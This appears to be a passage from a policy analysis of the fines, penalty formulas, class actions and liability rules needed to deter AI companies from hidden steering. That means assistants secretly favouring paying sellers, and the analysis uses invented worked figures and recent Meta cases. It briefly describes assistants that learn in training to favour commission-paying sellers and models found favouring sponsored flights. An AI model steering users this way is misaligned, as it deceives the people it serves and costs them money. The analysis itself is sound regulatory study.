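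Accounting fraud costs a company far more than the fine. When the fraud is revealed, part of the fall in its share price corrects a price that was based on false profits. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) separates this correction from the other losses. For every dollar by which companies had inflated their value, they lost that dollar and another $3.08. The paper attributes 36 cents of the extra loss to legal penalties and $2.71 to damaged reputation.

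The usual explanation for the difference is that pollution harms people who live near a factory and may never buy anything from it, while fraud harms the investors whose money the company needs. Armour, Mayer and Polo tested this idea in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), using penalties that British authorities imposed on financial companies. On average, the loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fine. Companies suffered this loss when their misconduct hurt customers or investors, but not when it hurt only third parties.

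Hidden steering hurts a company's own users, so it should damage the company's reputation more than pollution does, which would reduce the fine needed to deter it. In the earlier example, where the chance of sanction was 20 per cent, the company had to lose $5 billion if punished. If $2 billion of that came from users leaving, a fine of $3 billion would be enough. But the company's reputation suffers only if somebody exposes the steering, so the threat of scandal would not deter steering that nobody can detect. At the 1.6 per cent chance in the pessimistic estimate, the break-even penalty was $61 billion, and no plausible loss of users would account for much of that.

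Users would also have little reason to switch if they suspected that every assistant steered them. A fall in a company's share price can overstate the punishment, because investors also lower their valuation when the company has to give up the profit from a violation. Losing that profit only returns the company to where it would have been if it had acted honestly.

### Why do companies obey when fines are low?

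Many companies comply with the law even though they seem to have little to fear from breaking it. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), by the environmental economist Winston Harrington (not the Harrington of the cartel research), described this pattern among American polluters. Regulators seldom inspected polluters and seldom fined the ones they caught, yet most polluters appeared to comply most of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox because the break-even rule predicts the opposite.

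Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat companies differently depending on their record. Suppose a factory saves $100,000 a year by leaving its filters off. Inspectors visit 30 per cent of ordinary factories each year. They don't fine a first violation, but they put the factory on a watch list. Factories on the list have a 40 per cent chance of inspection each year and are fined $200,000 if caught violating. The expected fine on the list is therefore $80,000 a year, less than the saving, so violating seems profitable.

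A factory that always violates, however, soon ends up on the list for good and pays an average of $80,000 a year. Now suppose the regulator removes half of the listed factories that pass an inspection. A factory that complies while it is on the list then has a 20 per cent chance of getting off it each year. In the long run, it spends 60 per cent of its time on the list, running its filters, and the rest off the list with the filters switched off. That costs it an average of $60,000 a year, which is less than always violating. The factory never pays a fine, but the chance of returning to the ordinary group gives it an extra reason to comply while it is on the list. These figures are invented, but they show how a regulator can get a good deal of compliance from fines that are too small by the break-even rule.

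The FTC's consent orders resemble Harrington's watch list in that they expose a company to fines for its next violation. But good behaviour doesn't shorten an order's usual 20 years, so the company lacks the reward that makes the watch list effective. An AI company might have more reason to comply if passing several independent tests could end its order early.

Other researchers doubt that there is much of a paradox. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), Nyborg and Telle found many violations in Norwegian inspection records, but most were minor, and the regulator could credibly threaten companies with harsh penalties if they didn't correct serious ones. Fines can also affect companies that never pay them. In a study of American pulp and paper mills, *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine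 reduced violations statewide by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all the effect came from mills learning that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

That result is encouraging for a first case against an AI company, since its rivals would be watching. But mills have to measure and report their discharges regularly, and inspectors can check the figures. The evidence for the Harrington paradox depends on this kind of measurement. If authorities found few cases of hidden steering, AI companies might be honest despite low fines, or their steering might be going undetected.

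### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to stop. The best-known example is in Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents picked up their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about three dollars, for parents more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the centres with the fine, the number of late parents rose over the following weeks to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed there after the centres abolished the fine.

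One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. Once they could pay, they treated the extra time as a service, and abolishing the fine did not bring the guilt back. Another is that parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence of being late was paying three dollars. Before, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and perhaps feared that the centre would expel their child.

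The first explanation probably doesn't apply to a large company, which feels no guilt and likely already has lawyers and accountants estimating the cost of a violation. It may apply to the company's employees. An engineer might refuse to write a system prompt that deceives users, but agree to write one that the legal department describes as a manageable regulatory risk. No experiment has tested this in an AI company.

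The information explanation is more plausible for companies. If the first case of hidden steering ended in a small fine, every AI company would learn roughly what to expect, and those that had feared something worse could be emboldened. Meta's staff reasoned similarly when they compared the company's revenue from scam ads with the likely cost of a settlement. But the day-care fine was less than 1 per cent of the monthly fee, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a fine larger than the gain would backfire. Such a fine made Meta comply in Taiwan.

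### Which findings apply to AI companies?

The evidence from Meta is the most relevant because AI companies, like Meta, have detailed revenue data and staff who can estimate the cost of a rule. It applies best to deliberate steering, such as an instruction to favour a partner's hotels. Managers can compare the commission with the expected fine before they approve the instruction, and a large enough fine should lead them to reject it.

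If an assistant learns to favour paying sellers because its training rewarded sales, nobody may ever make that comparison. A fine can then work only by making managers worried enough to test the model and leave sales out of the training score. The cartel studies don't help here, since companies don't fix prices by accident. Research on pollution and workplace safety is more relevant, because those violations often result from carelessness. Its averages are too uncertain to show how much a larger fine would achieve, but inspections do give a careless company a reason to look for the problem before somebody else finds it.

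## Which penalty formula would be large enough?

The invented company from the worked example has a turnover of $20 billion, gains $1 billion from hidden steering and faces a 20 per cent chance of sanction, so the penalty must be $5 billion to remove the profit. Some laws limit fines with a turnover cap, a maximum share of the company's annual worldwide revenue. Others set a sum for each violation or a multiple of the gain, and any of these can rise for repeat offences. The turnover caps now in force would keep this company's fine well below $5 billion. Per-violation penalties can easily reach that amount, but they can also total trillions or almost nothing, depending on what a court counts as one violation.

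### A share of turnover

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for the practices it bans, including harmful manipulation. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, allows up to 6 per cent. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows up to 10 per cent for breaches of consumer law, and the regulator can impose the fine without going to court.

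| Law | Cap | Largest fine on $20 billion of turnover | Expected penalty at a 20% chance | Chance of sanction needed to remove a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 6% | $1.2 billion | $0.24 billion | 83% |
| AI Act, banned practices | 7% | $1.4 billion | $0.28 billion | 71% |
| UK consumer law | 10% | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | 50% |

UK law fits hidden steering best, because it has a general ban on misleading consumers. The AI Act's ban requires significant harm, and the DSA covers an assistant only if it counts as a platform or a search engine. The EU's main law on the subject, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, has weaker requirements for fines. In coordinated cross-border cases, member states must set the maximum fine at 4 per cent of turnover or higher, but this counts only turnover in the countries concerned. If the invented company made a quarter of its sales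 and gain in the EU, a 4 per cent fine would be $200 million and the gain $250 million. Unless a country had set a higher maximum, the company would profit even if it were certain to be punished.

Turnover is also a poor guide to what a company gained. A group with $400 billion of turnover, roughly Alphabet's size, could face a 7 per cent fine of $28 billion, enough to deter a $1 billion gain at a 3.6 per cent chance of sanction. For a specialised AI company that makes much of its money from recommendations, the same percentage may be less than the gain. The cap is also based on one year's turnover, however long the violation lasted. If steering brought in $1 billion a year for five years, the maximum fine under the AI Act for a company with $20 billion of turnover would still be $1.4 billion.

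The caps look stronger if the company can decide country by country. Steering only its European users would gain it $250 million, but the AI Act fine is still a share of its worldwide turnover, so an 18 per cent chance of sanction is enough to remove the gain. The caps also look stronger if the company steers everyone, because several authorities can fine it once the first has exposed the practice. The AI Act and UK maximum fines add up to $3.4 billion, which would remove the gain at a 29 per cent chance of sanction.

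These are upper limits, and authorities often impose far smaller fines. EU competition law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, but the Google Shopping fine was about 3 per cent of Alphabet's revenue the previous year.

### A fixed sum for each violation

The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, a figure it set in January 2025, but usually only from a company that has broken an existing order or one of the agency's formal rules. The maximum penalty for the invented company depends on how violations are counted. Suppose it earned its $1 billion over five years by redirecting 250 million purchases by 25 million users, making $4 on each purchase.

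| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The company's public promise of impartial advice | 1 | $53,088 |
| Each day of steering | 1,825 | $97 million |
| Each user | 25 million | $1.3 trillion |
| Each purchase | 250 million | $13 trillion |

The first two results would not deter anyone, and the last two are far more than any company could pay. In practice, a judge who counts by user has to choose a much lower figure, with little guidance from the statute. The company earned $4 per purchase, so at a 20 per cent chance of sanction, the break-even rule sets the penalty at a minimum of $20 per purchase, or $200 per user. If a legislature fixed the unit of counting, a per-unit penalty that small would be enough.

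New Mexico's privacy case against Meta, which ended in the $25 billion award of October 2026, shows how much a penalty can depend on how violations are counted. The state sued in 2021 over Meta's public statements about who could see Facebook users' data and how the company handled harmful content. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) explain in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that the jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading and multiplied them by their potential audience in the state. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) gives the result as 43,899,720 deceptive-practice violations, for statements made between 2010 and 2021. That is an average of about 1.7 million violations per statement, more than the state's 1.4 million active Facebook users. The state's lawyers had argued that Meta deceived all 2.1 million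 residents.

The total penalty was $219.5 billion at the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation. Judge Francis Mathew found the maximum justified, partly because employees had warned that Facebook couldn't keep its promises. He then reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

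Another New Mexico jury had applied the same law to Meta in March, in a case about children's safety. It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, for a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that the state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on a count of 207,800. The jury in the privacy case counted almost 600 times as many violations as the children's safety jury. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, now wants legislators to rewrite the law, and points out that the $5,000 maximum hasn't kept up with inflation for more than 50 years. A higher maximum could have increased the children's safety penalty, but probably not the privacy award, since the judge in that case went no higher than 11 per cent of the existing maximum.

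Meta is expected to appeal both the verdict and the penalty, although no filing had been reported by early December. Torrez thinks an appeal could take three or four years. Meta's lawyers say the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that counting people without such proof is the weakest part of the judgment. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suspected duplicate counting and asked how often the same company can deceive one person. If a court allowed one violation per active user, the maximum penalty would be $7 billion, and the penalty at the judge's rate of $570 per violation would be about $0.8 billion. If it counted each statement once, the maximum would be $130,000.

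An AI company would find the argument about proof harder to make. Its logs may record which user received which answer, and often what the user did next, so a state could count the people who saw a steered recommendation.

### A multiple of the gain

A penalty set as a multiple of disgorgement grows with the scheme, whatever the company's turnover. At a 20 per cent chance of sanction, the multiplier must be at least five to deter. Existing laws use lower multipliers. US federal criminal law allows a fine of twice the offender's gain or twice the victims' loss. In the worked example, that is $2 billion or $3 billion, and even the higher fine deters only if the chance of sanction is above 33 per cent. Since September 2018, the maximum penalty for each breach of Australian consumer law has included an option of three times the benefit, which would also deter only at a 33 per cent chance of sanction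 or higher.

The gain is hard to measure. In the Trivago case, estimates for the same conduct ranged from A$1.7 million to A$58 million. An AI company could argue that its recommendations would have been almost the same without the commissions.

Australia changes the formula when a court can't determine the benefit. The maximum can then be 30 per cent of the company's Australian turnover over the period of the breach, which is counted as at least a year. If such a rule covered all of the invented company's turnover, the maximum for a one-year breach would be $6 billion, compared with $3 billion if the court could establish the $1 billion gain. Apart from a count by user or purchase, the $6 billion maximum is the only one here that exceeds the break-even penalty. The rule would also give a company with good records a reason to produce them, which seems useful for hidden steering because usually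 only the company knows what it earned.

American judges are not normally instructed to consider the chance of escaping detection, but a federal appeals court did so in *United States v. Dish Network* (2020). It was reviewing a $280 million award against a television company over millions of unlawful telemarketing calls. The court told the trial judge to start from the harm rather than the company's wealth, and to apply a multiplier because many violations go unpunished. Dish settled for $210 million later that year, before anyone had worked out the multiplier.

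### Higher penalties for repeat offenders

Suppose the invented company can repeat its scheme, with the same gain and chance of sanction each time. The penalty is $1 billion for the first offence, $3 billion for the second and $9 billion for the third. After two sanctions the company stops, because another scheme would bring in $1 billion and cost an average of $1.8 billion in penalties. But with a 20 per cent chance of sanction, it completes ten schemes on average before it stops. By then it has gained $10 billion and paid $4 billion in penalties.

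Closer supervision after the first offence helps, but not enough. If a consent order raised the chance of a second sanction to 50 per cent, the company would stop after its first sanction. But by then it would have completed five schemes on average, gained $5 billion and paid $1 billion.

A heavy penalty for a second offence discourages a first offence mainly when a company wants to keep a clean record for a more profitable opportunity later. The threat takes away the chance to steer again, but the company would have given that up anyway by being honest from the start. If every opportunity is worth the same, the first penalty has to reach the break-even level by itself. Under American federal law, however, a first deception usually carries no fine.

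### What Meta agreed to pay the other states

Two months before the New Mexico ruling, in the middle of a trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that Facebook and Instagram are addictive and harm children. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety* (2026) lists the recipients as 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. With a separate Texas agreement, the total could reach about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Both agreements also require changes to the apps. New Mexico and Florida refused to join the multistate settlement.

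Meta may never pay the full sum. According to Calvert (2026) in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Meta owes about $5.3 billion of it only if YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each pay about $5.3 billion. If they don't, the multistate deal costs Meta about $11.8 billion. The condition reduces Meta's risk of losing young users to rivals with looser rules. It also gives the states a strong reason to pursue those rivals, because getting both to meet the condition would yield almost $16 billion in total.

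Eastman (2026) reports in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the deal a "weak payoff attempt". One could also object that the deal goes too far, because states are using one company's settlement to set rules and prices for two others that never agreed to them. A condition of this kind still has some appeal for hidden steering, because a company that fears losing commissions to less honest rivals might accept a strict ban sooner if the authorities had committed to pursuing those rivals too.

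The document also contains a second settlement. According to *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026), 46 states and two territories gave up their claims over the Cambridge Analytica scandal for $459.3 million, an average of less than $10 million each. They also released Meta from related claims based on facts not yet known, much as the FTC did in 2019. New Mexico, which sued alone over the same scandal and other statements, won 54 times as much as the 48 others combined.

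### From the announced sum to the payment

A company deciding whether to steer should care how much it will eventually pay, and when. In New Mexico, the judge cut the calculated penalty by 89 per cent before announcing it, and an appeal could remove most of the rest. In the multistate settlement, nearly a third of the announced total depends on other companies.

Tax deductions can further reduce what a settlement costs a company. Since the end of 2017, American companies generally can't deduct government penalties from their taxable income. They can deduct restitution and the cost of coming into compliance if the settlement identifies the money as such. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, $1 billion of deductible restitution costs the company $790 million after tax, so it has a reason to bargain over how the settlement labels the payment.

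A penalty that the company can't deduct deters more than the simple break-even rule suggests, because the company has already paid tax on its gain. If it kept $790 million of the $1 billion after tax, a penalty of about $4 billion is enough at a 20 per cent chance of sanction.

Instalments weaken a penalty in the same way as delay. If the company can earn 8 per cent a year, a $5 billion penalty paid in ten equal yearly instalments without interest, starting a year after the judgment, is worth only about $3.4 billion on the day of the judgment.

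Interest can reverse this effect. New Mexico's award grows by 15 per cent, or about $3.75 billion, a year until Meta pays. Unless Meta can earn more than 15 per cent a year on the money, an unsuccessful appeal will make the penalty heavier. But the interest runs only from October 2026, and since 2010 Meta has had the use of anything it earned from the earliest statements.

The US constitution limits how large a penalty can be. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) as a ban on penalties grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. It ruled that the government could not keep all of the $357,144 in cash that a traveller had failed to report taking abroad. In 2019 the Court confirmed that the limit also binds the states. The Court has never settled whether the limit protects companies, but they can also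 invoke the right to due process, which rules out wildly disproportionate statutory penalties. Meta has raised both arguments, and Ormerod says it could take them to the Supreme Court if it loses in New Mexico. Daryl Lim, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, doubts that the award's size is enough to overturn it, since the state's law allows a penalty for each wilful violation.

Courts compare a penalty with the offence being punished, while the break-even rule also accounts for undetected offences. For the invented company, the rule requires a penalty of five times the gain, or a little over three times the harm, which is close to the triple damages in antitrust law. At the pessimistic 1.6 per cent chance of sanction, it requires 61 times the gain, which a judge might well call grossly disproportional. In a 1996 case on punitive damages, the Supreme Court accepted that a higher ratio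 may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. An authority could extend that argument to fines, though probably not as far as 61 times the gain.

### What should an AI company now expect?

None of these cases concerned steering, but they raise the penalty a company can plausibly fear. Until 2026, the $5 billion that Facebook paid in 2019 was the obvious upper reference point for a penalty for deceiving users in the United States. Then, within three months, Meta agreed to guaranteed payments of more than twice that amount, and a judge ordered it to pay five times that amount in a single state.

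Meta's shares traded 2 per cent higher after the New Mexico ruling, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026). The company was worth about $1.8 trillion, so an unexpected loss of $25 billion should have lowered the price by about 1.4 per cent. Investors may have feared the $35 billion or more that the state wanted, or they may expect an appeal court to reduce the award. Meta was also due to publish its quarterly results that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the ruling. New Mexico's lawyers had argued that only a penalty that affected the share price would make the company change, and this one had not lowered the price by that afternoon.

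The award is also less severe relative to Meta's size, at about an eighth of its annual revenue of just over $200 billion. An eighth of the invented company's annual revenue would be $2.5 billion, half the break-even penalty.

Rare, very large awards raise the average penalty less than one might think. Suppose nine in ten companies caught steering settle for $0.5 billion, and the tenth pays $10 billion. The average penalty is then $1.45 billion. For the average to reach $5 billion, nearly half the companies would have to pay $10 billion.

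The clearer change may be in the chance of sanction. A company can no longer assume that a federal settlement ends the matter, because one that settles with the FTC and 46 states can still lose to another state. If each of 50 state attorneys general had a 1 per cent chance of bringing a successful case, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 per cent. Their decisions are not independent, because states share evidence and often sue together, and many would not sue unless someone else exposed the practice first.

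Meta was penalized for its public statements, so an AI company might draw the unwelcome lesson that the easiest way to reduce a similar risk is to say less. If the company had never promised impartial advice, a state could not count violations by multiplying such a promise by the population. The company could still be liable for the impression its assistant creates, but that is harder to prove and to count.

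### The case against very large penalties

Meta told the New Mexico court that a $40 billion penalty would make legitimate businesses "flee New Mexico in droves", according to MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026). The arithmetic gives this claim some support, although it sounds exaggerated. If two fifths of Meta's revenue comes from the United States, and New Mexico contributes in line with its population, Meta earns about $0.5 billion a year there. The $25 billion award would then equal about 50 years of that revenue. A company that expected such a penalty even for honest mistakes would do better to leave the state.

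An honest company should not expect to face such a large penalty. The jury found that Meta had misled people wilfully, and it cleared the company over three of the 29 statements. When Meta faced fines in Taiwan larger than its profit there, it obeyed the rule and stayed. The objection to large penalties is stronger for favouritism that a model picked up in training, which is a reason to reserve the highest penalties for secret payments and written instructions.

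Another objection is that the results are arbitrary. One state received $25 billion, while 48 other states and territories shared $459 million for claims arising from the same scandal. In theory only the average penalty matters for deterrence, but managers must be able to estimate it, and nobody at Facebook in 2010 could have foreseen that a penalty would be calculated by multiplying 26 statements by the population of New Mexico. A penalty that nobody foresaw punishes the company but could not have deterred it. A fixed sum per affected user, published in advance, would be easier to predict.

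Large penalties also give authorities a financial interest in the outcome. New Mexico's constitution reserves this money for school construction and other capital projects, and Torrez joked that $25 billion might pay for several hundred years of school building. A state that benefits this way might choose defendants for their wealth rather than the harm they caused. But the same incentive can make up for a small enforcement budget. The chance of being punished for hidden steering may be low, so a state that seeks out cases for the money could do more good than harm.

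The most practical objection is that a large enough penalty might ruin the company, and its users and employees would suffer for a decision they had no part in. Paying $5 billion in cash could force the invented company to close a useful service. In 1981 the law professor John Coffee proposed an "equity fine", in which a convicted company would issue new shares to a victims' compensation fund instead of paying cash. If the invented company were worth $100 billion, it would hand over shares worth $5 billion and keep its cash for running the business. Existing shareholders, including managers paid in shares, who may have approved the steering, would bear the loss. The maximum penalty would then depend on the company's value, which for an AI company can be many times its annual revenue.

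## Would liability and private lawsuits deter better than fines?

A company that steers its users may have to compensate them as well as pay a fine, but compensation alone would hardly deter it. In the running example, hidden steering earns the company $1 billion and costs users $1.5 billion. If one in ten harmed users is compensated in full, the company pays $150 million in compensation when it is sanctioned. At a 20 per cent chance of sanction, the expected cost is $30 million, or 3 per cent of the gain. One in ten is realistic, because FTC staff found a median filing rate of 9 per cent in a 2019 study of American consumer settlements that required people to file a claim.

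The loss comes to $60 for each of 25 million users, and hardly any of them know about it. A user who found out would still have to show what an honest assistant would have recommended. In *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages* (Miceli and Stone, 2010), suing is worthwhile for a victim only if the chance of winning, multiplied by the total award (compensation plus any punitive damages), is at least the cost of suing. With $60 of compensation, no punitive damages and an even chance of winning, a lawsuit is worth $30 to the user. Filing one in a US federal court costs about $400, before any lawyer's fee.

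### Suing as a group

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Twenty-five million claims of $60 make a case worth $1.5 billion, and lawyers who expect a share of that have a reason to look for hidden steering even when the FTC is busy with other cases. They first have to convince a judge that the users' claims have enough in common. That should be possible if the same line in a system prompt made the assistant favour a partner's hotels for every user. If the company steered each user differently, it can argue that every claim needs a separate inquiry into what the assistant recommended and what the user would otherwise have booked.

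Lawyers also need a plausible suspicion before a judge lets them demand internal documents, so most private lawsuits would probably come after a journalist, an employee or an authority had exposed the steering. They would do more to increase what the company pays than its chance of being caught.

Many companies block class actions through their terms of service. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class waiver makes each customer bring a separate case. The Supreme Court upheld this combination in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). The couple in that case complained of paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones that the company had advertised as free. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers contained both clauses, although new users could opt out within 30 days.

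Customers can sometimes put pressure on a company by filing thousands of arbitration cases at once, because the company usually pays a fee for each. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after receiving about 75,000 demands, many about recordings by its Alexa voice assistant. But lawyers can recruit that many people only once the complaint is public.

Federal arbitration law overrides state law, so a real solution has to come from Congress. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would let classes of users sue AI developers. It would also void any term of service that waives a right or "proscribes any forum or procedure". This wording seems to cover arbitration clauses and class waivers, but the bill never mentions arbitration, and the Supreme Court has tended to enforce these clauses unless Congress clearly ruled them out.

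### A fixed sum for each user

Statutory damages are a sum set by law that a victim can collect without proving how much they lost. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would apply them to hidden steering more directly than any other bill described here. Rep. Seth Magaziner introduced it in August 2026, citing a study in which models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones, according to his office's *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026). An AI company would have to disclose any payment that influenced an answer, including one that led the assistant to leave out a competitor. It would also have to disclose affiliate links, which would settle most doubts about commissions that don't affect the ranking.

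A user injured by a violation could claim their actual loss or up to $1,000, whichever is greater. A judge could triple the award if the company acted knowingly, and a company that lost would pay the user's legal fees. If one in ten of the 25 million users collected $1,000, the company would pay $2.5 billion, half of the break-even penalty. Tripling the awards would bring the total to $7.5 billion, which exceeds that penalty. But "up to $1,000" also allows a judge to award $20, and the bill leaves arbitration clauses in place.

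Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them collect damages, because the bureau had not sent the others' reports to anyone. A user whom the assistant steered to an equally good hotel at the same price might likewise get nothing. The bill also allows lawsuits in state courts, which don't have to follow that rule.

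Larger awards also attract more lawsuits, which complicates the usual advice to set the penalty by dividing the harm by the chance of sanction. Hylton and Miceli (2005), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, give the example of an injury for which only one victim in ten sues. The usual rule would multiply damages by ten, but if the larger award persuades every victim to sue, the injurer pays ten times the harm. They estimate that doubling damages would be about right for American injury cases as a whole. The estimate doesn't apply to hidden steering, because their model assumes that victims know who harmed them.

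Hylton and Miceli also show that lawsuits over small losses can cost society more than they prevent. In their example, an injury costs the victim $100, a lawsuit costs each side $61, and a $20 precaution reduces the chance of injury from 75 to 25 per cent. The total cost of injuries, precautions and lawsuits averages $75.50 if victims sue, compared with $75 if nobody can. A class action weakens this objection because millions of people can share the cost of one lawsuit.

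### Punitive damages

Juries can add punitive damages to compensation when a company has behaved especially badly. In economic theory, these damages should make up for the cases in which the injurer escapes. If the chance of sanction is 20 per cent, they should equal four times the harm. Courts rarely reason this way, and usually ask how malicious the defendant was. A survey of cases from 1991 and 1992, cited by Miceli and Stone, found punitive damages in only 6 per cent of plaintiffs' victories, and two dozen states introduced caps on them between 1985 and 2007.

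The US constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, so lawyers treat nine times as a rough maximum. If compensation is $150 million, that allows $1.35 billion in punitive damages. The company then pays $1.5 billion in total, well short of the $5 billion break-even penalty. To reach $5 billion under this guideline, a court would have to award $500 million in compensation, enough to pay a third of the harmed users.

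The Court added that when compensation is already substantial, the constitution may limit punitive damages to the same amount, rather than nine times as much. In 2007 it also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, although the economic theory calls for higher damages to account for those people. The exception for injuries that are hard to detect might help, but no court has decided whether it applies to an AI assistant.

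| What the company pays if sanctioned | Amount | Expected cost at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to one user in ten | $150 million | $30 million |
| The same, plus equal punitive damages | $300 million | $60 million |
| The same, plus nine times as much in punitive damages | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| Compensation to every user | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| $1,000 to one user in ten | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
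| $3,000 to one user in ten, for a knowing violation | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Only the last row exceeds the $1 billion gain. A company that faces a fine as well would have to add the two together.

### Who has to prove what

Larger awards don't help users who can't prove their case. A legislature could shift the burden of proof to companies that can't produce their system prompts or training scores, requiring them to show that payments did not influence their answers. In the example, an authority that detects the steering has a 60 per cent chance of punishing the company. If shifting the burden raised that to 90 per cent, the overall chance of punishment would rise from 20 to 30 per cent and the break-even penalty would fall from $5 billion to $3.3 billion.

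American federal courts already let juries assume that lost electronic records would have hurt a company's case, but only if the company got rid of them on purpose. This rule usually doesn't apply when a company routinely deletes records after a few months, unless it should have expected a lawsuit.

The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect from an incident that ordinarily happens only when a product is defective. That inference works better for an exploding battery than for a bad hotel recommendation, because honest assistants also recommend mediocre hotels. Under the EU's new product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. But the law covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a traveller who overpaid couldn't use it.

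Reversing the burden of proof could also punish honest companies that lost records by accident or deleted them to protect users' privacy. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would generally forbid companies from keeping chat logs for more than two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A court could hardly fault a company for lacking older logs if it had obeyed such a law. The reversal would work better for system prompts, training scores and contracts with sellers, which contain little personal information.

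### Steering that nobody ordered

When a model learns favouritism from training that rewarded sales, the choice between negligence and strict liability matters more. Under negligence, the company pays for the harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by not testing the model. Strict liability makes it pay even if it took reasonable care.

Suppose such favouritism earns the company $1 billion and costs users $1.5 billion. A standard test costs $10 million and lets the company remove half of the favouritism, and courts regard a company that runs the test as careful. The company could also leave sales out of the training score, which would end both the gain and the harm. The table shows the company's average result for each choice, assuming it fully compensates every harmed user whenever it has to pay.

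| Company's choice | Negligence, certain to pay | Strict liability, certain to pay | Negligence, 20% chance | Strict liability, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −$0.50 billion | −$0.50 billion | $0.70 billion | $0.70 billion |
| Test and remove half | $0.49 billion | −$0.26 billion | $0.49 billion | $0.34 billion |
| Leave sales out of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company is certain to pay damages, under a negligence rule it would run the test but do nothing more, and users would still lose $0.75 billion. Under strict liability, it would leave sales out of the training score. If the chance of paying is only 20 per cent, doing nothing is most profitable under either rule. Strict liability may raise that chance, since nobody has to prove carelessness, but doing nothing is still most profitable at 33 per cent. Strict liability therefore needs higher damages or better detection.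 Multiplying damages by five would restore the results in the first two columns.

Liability also requires someone who can be held responsible. Employers are normally liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this works only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI model can't commit one because it isn't a legal person. Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, deals with this by treating the developer as the manufacturer and ruling out the defence that the model "acted on its own". The Future of Life Institute's separate proposal for strict liability covers only catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't apply to shopping advice.

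The AI LEAD Act covers learned steering, perhaps better than intended. Product liability traditionally excludes purely financial losses, but the bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". Its definition of a product's design includes unexpected behaviours and the choice of training data. Its strict liability applies only to "unreasonably dangerous" products, which would not cover an assistant that steers users to overpriced hotel rooms. However, a developer would also be liable if a user was harmed because its product failed to match an express promise. A company that had promised impartial answers could then be liable for learned favouritism even if it had been careful, though it could avoid this risk by promising less.

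Magaziner's bill does not require intent for the basic award of up to $1,000, so it might cover a model that learned in training to favour sellers who pay commissions. The company may not know which answers that training influenced, so it could comply only by putting a notice on every answer or by leaving commissions out of training. The bill would not cover a company that favours its own products, because no outside seller pays for the preference.

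### What lawmakers and courts have done so far

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Magaziner's would help private plaintiffs and also let the FTC seek a civil penalty for a first knowing violation. In October, Congresswoman Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

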